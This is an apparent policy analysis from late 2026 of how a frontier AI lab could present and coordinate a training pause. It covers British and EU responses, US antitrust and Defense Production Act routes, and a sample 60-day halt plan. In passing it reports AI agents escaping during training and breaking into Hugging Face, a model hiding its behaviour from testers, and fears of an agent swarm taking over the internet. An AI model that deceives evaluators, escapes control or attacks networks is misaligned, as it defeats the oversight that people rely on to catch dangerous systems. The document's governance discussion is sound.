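In its 2024 manifesto, Labour pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Hansen, *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*). By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do this.

Members of Parliament have pressed for AI legislation since the summer. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban the development of superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting around human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system. Unlike most British proposals, it could therefore cover the training of AI systems as well as their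 release. But bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one lacked government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of MPs that international principles should come before a national law. He gave no timetable for a law.

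Meanwhile the government has a cybersecurity bill, meant mainly to protect services such as hospitals and power supplies. In October AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he would look at adding the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses to the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that even the duty to report incidents might fall only on their victims. If so, the bill would not require an American lab that halted to tell Britain why.

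Burnham's plan is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 countries will agree to at their summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. They do not include slowing AI development. Even these aims may be hard to agree on, because Trump opposes global AI rules.

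### Who decides what Britain can test

AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter that month, AISI said no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was confident that this would continue, but he admitted that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that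 the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers.

If a lab halts and wants an outside opinion, AISI could try to reproduce the behaviour that alarmed it. Officials in Washington might find AISI's confirmation harder to dismiss than the lab's own warning. But if they thought the halt was hurting the United States, they could ask the lab not to share the model with AISI, which has no legal power to demand it.

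### The offers to Anthropic

Britain's treatment of Anthropic after the Pentagon excluded it is the best evidence that a foreign government might court a lab that had angered Washington. In April 2026, staff at Britain's technology department drew up proposals for the company, ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing there. The prime minister's office supported the work, and staff planned to present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in May, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, citing the Financial Times.

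Anthropic announced a London expansion that same month. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) reports the view that the expansion might be a "political signal" to the US. The company also had ordinary reasons to expand there, since it called London one of its most important research and commercial hubs outside the US.

The British proposals would not have protected Anthropic from the US government. The Commerce Department's June order would have denied British researchers in an enlarged London office access to the company's newest models. Neither an office nor a stock listing would have given the company the computing power it gets from American data centres.

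### Europe's money and postponed rules

The EU turned towards growth in the same week as Vance's speech. In Paris on 11 February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a programme that aims to raise €200 billion for AI, most of it from private investors. It includes a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", computing centres where European companies and scientists could train very large models. The Commission wanted four or five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

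Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, together they would provide less than 6 per cent of the computing power that Berg and Ho thought an American national project could pool. The gigafactories could help Mistral a great deal without making it a rival to OpenAI.

Mistral has relied more on private money. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch chipmaking equipment company. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, also took part. The total is more than twice what Britain's latest Budget added for testing AI and for cyber defences, but small compared with American labs' compute agreements.

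Also in February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The withdrawal reduced the threat of lawsuits that Sacks thought would make labs careful. Some threat remains because a separate directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes software companies liable for defective products.

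The EU then postponed part of its main AI law, the AI Act. According to the National Law Review, an "Omnibus" law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These rules mostly concern how companies use AI, so the delay matters little to a lab deciding whether to continue training. The rules for general-purpose models matter much more, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

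### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI acting outside human control. The Commission can demand documents and, if the answers are not enough, evaluate a model itself. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' own results.

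The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for inadequate safeguards (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). A company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, six times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost.

The Commission used its new powers quickly. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of advanced models and others about copyright and training data. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic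 after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had briefed the Commission privately in July, before the incidents became public.

Whether the Act covers unfinished models is less certain. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies might challenge that reading in court. On either view, the Act would not normally cover a model that stayed inside the lab, or the decision to stop training it.

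### What a halt would probably bring

Neither government has yet faced a long halt by an American lab. Burnham spoke to Amodei on 28 November, two days before Anthropic announced its delay, but the British government's account of the call does not mention a delay. The table's entries are therefore inferences from what the two governments did in 2025 and 2026.

| Response | Britain | European Union |
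|---|---|---|
| Money for domestic developers | Little change | Continues, mostly for other reasons |
| Invitation to the halted lab | Likely if Washington punishes it | Less likely |
| Testing | Most likely, but needs consent | Possible as its test environments become ready |
| Legal powers | None over training | Most likely, against models on sale in Europe |

Britain would probably offer help with testing first. On 30 November Burnham offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluations, and the extra £500 million in the Budget went to testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham said that a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. Narayan had told labs in October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the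 system" (Tech.eu, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*, 2026). Having said this, Narayan would find it awkward to criticise a lab for stopping.

An invitation would depend more on how Washington responded to a halt. British officials approached Anthropic after its public fight with the Pentagon gave them an opening. If the US government ignored a halt, as it mostly did in 2026, British officials would have less to offer.

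In the EU, the Commission would be more likely to use its legal powers. Suppose the San Francisco lab told the Commission that its unreleased model had hidden its behaviour from testers. The Commission could require the lab's rivals to hand over documents on whether the models they sell in Europe do the same, and could test those models if the documents were inadequate. CAISI has not been instructed to ask rivals about this, and AISI cannot make them answer. The Commission would have less power over a rival's next model, which might be the dangerous one.

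The Commission might also investigate the lab that gave the warning, because Virkkunen has said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also suspected that such warnings might be marketing. A halt would address part of her concern, but the Commission might still ask whether the lab's older models were safe to sell. The risk of an investigation could make a lab's lawyers reluctant to describe exactly what the lab had found.

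Funding for Mistral would probably continue with or without a halt. InvestAI began more than a year before OpenAI's first pause, and a halted lab's existing models would remain on sale in Europe. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives European politicians a better argument for funding Mistral than a halt would, because it cut off European customers without notice. An outright halt by all the American labs might also strengthen the argument, since investors would have longer to help a European company catch up. But a company well behind the leaders would have to catch up before public money could help it advance the frontier.

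European pressure could also make Washington more likely to back the labs that continue. If the Commission restricted a rival's model because of a halted lab's warning, American officials might see a foreign regulator attacking an American company. One of CAISI's tasks is to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation, and in September 2025 Trump threatened trade action after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. He could defend the rival in the same way, and the lab that gave the warning might be blamed.

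## How a lab can present and coordinate a pause

A lab that pauses can choose what to stop, whom to tell first, what reason to give, when to restart and what to offer on China. It cannot control how officials react, but each choice can make Washington less likely to back its rivals. The lab can also try to get its competitors to pause at the same time, which would leave officials with no domestic rival to back, but antitrust law makes such an agreement risky.

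### What to stop

A lab that halts training can protect its government work by keeping its existing models running, as OpenAI did in 2026, and by delivering any security fixes it has promised. It can also continue building data centres, so it doesn't give up land, electricity or chip orders that officials could steer to a competitor.

A narrow halt is easier to defend but may leave the danger in place. If agents keep escaping during reinforcement learning, the lab can stop that stage and continue its other research. If the lab's staff don't know why a model deceives its testers, they have no good reason to expect the next model to be honest, so they would probably have to delay pretraining too.

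### Whom to tell first

A lab that briefs officials before it announces a halt can describe the danger in its own words. Anthropic did not get that chance in June. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive called the administration about Fable 5 on a Thursday, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came at 5:21 p.m. the next day. The department denies acting on a phone call, but Anthropic still had to respond at short notice to another company's findings about its model.

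CAISI is the obvious agency for the lab to contact first, along with the NSA if the danger involves hacking. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials do not block releases under CAISI's testing agreements, though their reviews could affect when and how models are released. On the same day, the lab can assure the agencies that use its models that their service will continue.

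*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by 30 July, Sam Altman had said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI did not disclose the pause's scope and length until 18 August, so an official who had heard only Altman's remark could not have known whether the company had stopped all training or only one kind.

Briefing officials early may also lead them to impose controls. In June, Commerce restricted two finished models over what Anthropic considered a minor flaw. An official who learns that an unfinished model is dangerous might restrict the lab's older models too, or ask the lab to finish the new one for an intelligence agency. Staying silent is also risky, because the Super Intelligence Force has warned companies against late notification. The lab can protect itself a little by stopping the training run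 before it briefs anyone, and by briefing several agencies so that no single office controls the information.

### What reason to give, and when to restart

Officials are more likely to see a pause as a repair if the lab names a specific failure and its remedy. During its September pause, OpenAI found and fixed escape routes before restarting, which looks like the corrective action the Force later said it expected. By contrast, Trump dismissed the labs' general warnings as a hoax, though that may have been partly because they came with requests for regulation, which he also disliked.

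A lab cannot always honestly give a specific reason for a pause. If a model hides its behaviour and nobody knows why, calling the problem a security flaw would lead officials to expect a quick patch. They would have good reason to distrust the lab when no patch came.

Security language may also strengthen the race framing the lab is trying to avoid. The blog Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* argues that Anthropic is "trapped by the assumptions it shares with the administration". Anthropic wants America to use its control over technology to stay ahead of China. In the blog's view, the same idea gives a president wide discretion over American labs, because national security tools such as export controls involve little public process. A lab could avoid some of this by describing its pause as a way to prevent accidents in American hospitals or power stations,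 without mentioning America's lead over China. But officials could still treat a model that can attack power stations as a weapon they want.

The end condition also affects how officials see the pause. An agency can plan around a 60-day pause more easily than an indefinite one. But if the lab sets only a date, it may restart without having fixed the safety problem.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose linking pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer would stop work on it and other developers would pause work on similar models. They would restart once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though these experts may disagree about what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

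A lab could combine the two by naming a date on which it will repeat the failed test, and restarting only if the model passes. It would also have to name who judges the result. Amodei suggests outside evaluators such as METR, but Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties do not show that either evaluator would give a false result, but a lab that wants to convince the White House should ask CAISI to repeat the test too.

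### The letter, the essay and OpenAI's pauses

The three best-known attempts to slow AI development in 2026 asked for very different things.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. In the text quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Companies and countries might need more time, but each is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

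The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the labs did not ask anyone to stop. An official could therefore agree to their request without giving up any of the American lead. But the tools they requested, such as ways to check what another lab is training, could take years to build, and the letter did not commit the labs to slowing down in the meantime.

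In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

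His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

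Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so a lab could follow his plan without pausing. In the November sequel, he proposed that legislation also include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

| | Employees' letter | Amodei's essay | OpenAI's pauses |
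|---|---|---|---|
| What slows down | Nothing until the tools exist | Capabilities across the industry | Some of one company's training |
| Who has to act | Governments | Labs, then governments | OpenAI |
| When it ends | Not specified | Once safety work keeps up | Once OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards |
| Approach to China | An international effort | Chip controls, and talks | No condition attached |

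OpenAI's design gave officials the least to object to, because it required nothing from them or from other companies. Sacks wrote in September that labs that simply slowed down would "buy goodwill for the next conversation", but that demanding their preferred regulations in return would look like blackmail. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post and describes him as chairing the president's science council, which is to write the Force's report on controlling models. His promise isn't binding, but it suggests that a lab should announce a halt first and campaign for laws separately. In November, Anthropic instead announced its delay in an essay on legislation.

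### What to offer on China

A lab can try to show officials that its pause won't help Chinese developers. It can protect its model weights against theft and make its models harder to distil, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since the autumn. These measures cost the lab money, which makes them more convincing than promises.

Chip controls would do more, but only the government can impose them. In his essay, Amodei urged policymakers to withhold advanced chips from China and crack down on smuggling so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Trump administration tightened chip controls in November, so a lab that pauses now can support an existing policy.

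The offer makes cooperation with Beijing harder. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best if America has a secure lead. That may be right if Chinese officials are more willing to negotiate when they are behind, but they may instead refuse to discuss limits with a country that is trying to hold them back.

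Researchers have also published plans for how the United States might slow AI development. ChinaTalk cites the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the think tank Carnegie Endowment, and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought. According to ChinaTalk, nobody had combined such plans with estimates of how much China gains by copying American models. Its article tries to do so for two kinds of proposal.

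One kind of pause limits the compute that labs use or how far they let AI automate research. A lab can answer the objection about China by explaining that a large cut in compute shrinks the American lead less than people expect, because each further gain in capability requires multiplying the compute. On the Institute for Progress's scale, if American labs used only half their compute, their advantage over Chinese labs would fall from 16 times to eight, and the lead they could expect from compute alone would fall from 13 months to just under ten. That estimate leaves out what China gains by copying and assumes that the reduction lasts long enough to have its full effect.

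The other kind makes labs wait longer before releasing finished models. This protects the lead better, because Chinese labs must wait too, but it would not help with a model that is dangerous during training.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. Its argument is stronger for modest limits than for a complete year-long halt, which could use up the whole US lead.

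### Why the labs cannot simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court might put a joint pause in this category because it is an agreement between competitors not to develop products.

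Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently, because a disaster could harm millions of people who never bought the product. But a lab that relied on that difference would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

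The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. If each lab decides for itself to stop, even under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. The risk is greater if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests its models and triggers pauses, and greatest if the labs promise one another to stop. Felstead points out that the clear commitments, checks and penalties that make a joint pause work also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

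*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that labs would be safer if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule. That would produce shared knowledge but would not stop one lab from overtaking another.

Sacks told the labs to stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He does not enforce antitrust law, so his refusal of a waiver was political, not legal. He is right that one lab can stop without a waiver, but a lab that fears being overtaken needs some assurance that the others will stop too. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

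A post defending Anthropic, archived by The Code, replies that the company wants to slow only the very best models, not developers that are catching up. This answers the complaint about newcomers fairly well, but not the worry that the leaders would stop competing with one another while still charging for their existing models. Officials would also still have a rival to back, because a developer slightly behind the frontier could keep training until it caught up.

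### Ways to get permission

Labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advice. Either process often takes months, according to Just Security. Even a favourable letter would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws supported pacing and urged the labs to coordinate, but they cannot grant immunity either.

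Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at defined danger levels would be the cleanest solution, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but also the least likely in the near term. He adds that the Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could at least clarify for labs when courts should weigh a pause under the rule of reason.

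Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already offers companies some protection. Unlike most of the act, it does not expire when Congress fails to renew the rest. The procedure has six main stages:

1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*.
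2. He can delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. That official must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to approach them.
3. The official issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, again with the attorney general's approval.
4. The companies draft an agreement at meetings that the official chairs and that the Justice Department and FTC attend. The government normally gives seven days' public notice, and it can close the meetings to protect secrets.
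5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.
6. The agreement takes effect and lasts up to five years, unless the government renews it.

Companies that follow the procedure and keep to the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, unless they acted in order to violate antitrust law. The U.S. Code gives no immunity outside that defence, so a private understanding between labs would not be protected merely because national security was at stake.

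The procedure is slow, even in an emergency. Trump delegated this power for the Covid-19 pandemic in March 2020, and the resulting agreement on medical supplies took effect nearly five months later, on 17 August, according to FEMA, the federal disaster agency. The munitions arrangement of June 2026 took even longer. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes it as allowing collaboration that might otherwise look anti-competitive.

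Both precedents were meant to increase supply, whereas a joint pause would restrict it. The labs could argue that agents breaking into American networks threaten national defence, and that a joint halt is a preparedness measure. But they would first have to persuade a president who opposes a slowdown. They would also be inviting him to take charge of their cooperation under the same act that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, and once he had gathered them to discuss a pause, he might decide to organise them to go faster instead.

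### An illustrative 60-day halt

No lab has tried the following illustrative plan in full. In it, the made-up San Francisco lab, which has a two-month lead, cannot get approval for a joint pause in time, so it pauses alone.

| Day | What the lab does | What this is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops the run and locks down the weights, but keeps existing services and construction going | An agency needing a new supplier, or a spy finishing the model |
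| 1 to 4 | Briefs CAISI and offers it supervised access, then reassures government customers | Officials hearing a rival's version first |
| 5 | Announces the failure, the scope of the halt and the date of the retest, without asking for new laws | Officials seeing a retreat or a bid for regulation |
| 5 to 45 | Looks for the cause, and offers the test to any developer that wants it | Other labs missing the same problem |
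| 30 | Reports progress to officials and the public | Suspicion that the halt is a publicity stunt |
| 45 to 59 | Lets CAISI and an outside evaluator repeat the test | The lab judging its own work |
| 60 | Restarts if the model passes, or explains why it needs more time | A restart without a remedy |

On day 5, the lab also supports the existing chip controls and describes how it is protecting its weights, but it does not make its pause depend on what the government does about China. It does not ask competitors for promises. Its lawyers could request a business review letter for a future joint pause, though they should not expect an answer by day 60.

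The pause delays the frontier by about two months if the rival gets no help, or about six weeks if officials give the rival two weeks of extra progress. The lab can make such help less likely, but it cannot stop an agency from offering it.

The plan depends heavily on the tests. Since the model might deceive CAISI too, the lab should share the records that first alarmed its staff. If the model fails again on day 60, the lab would have to extend the halt just as its rival reached the level at which the lab had stopped.
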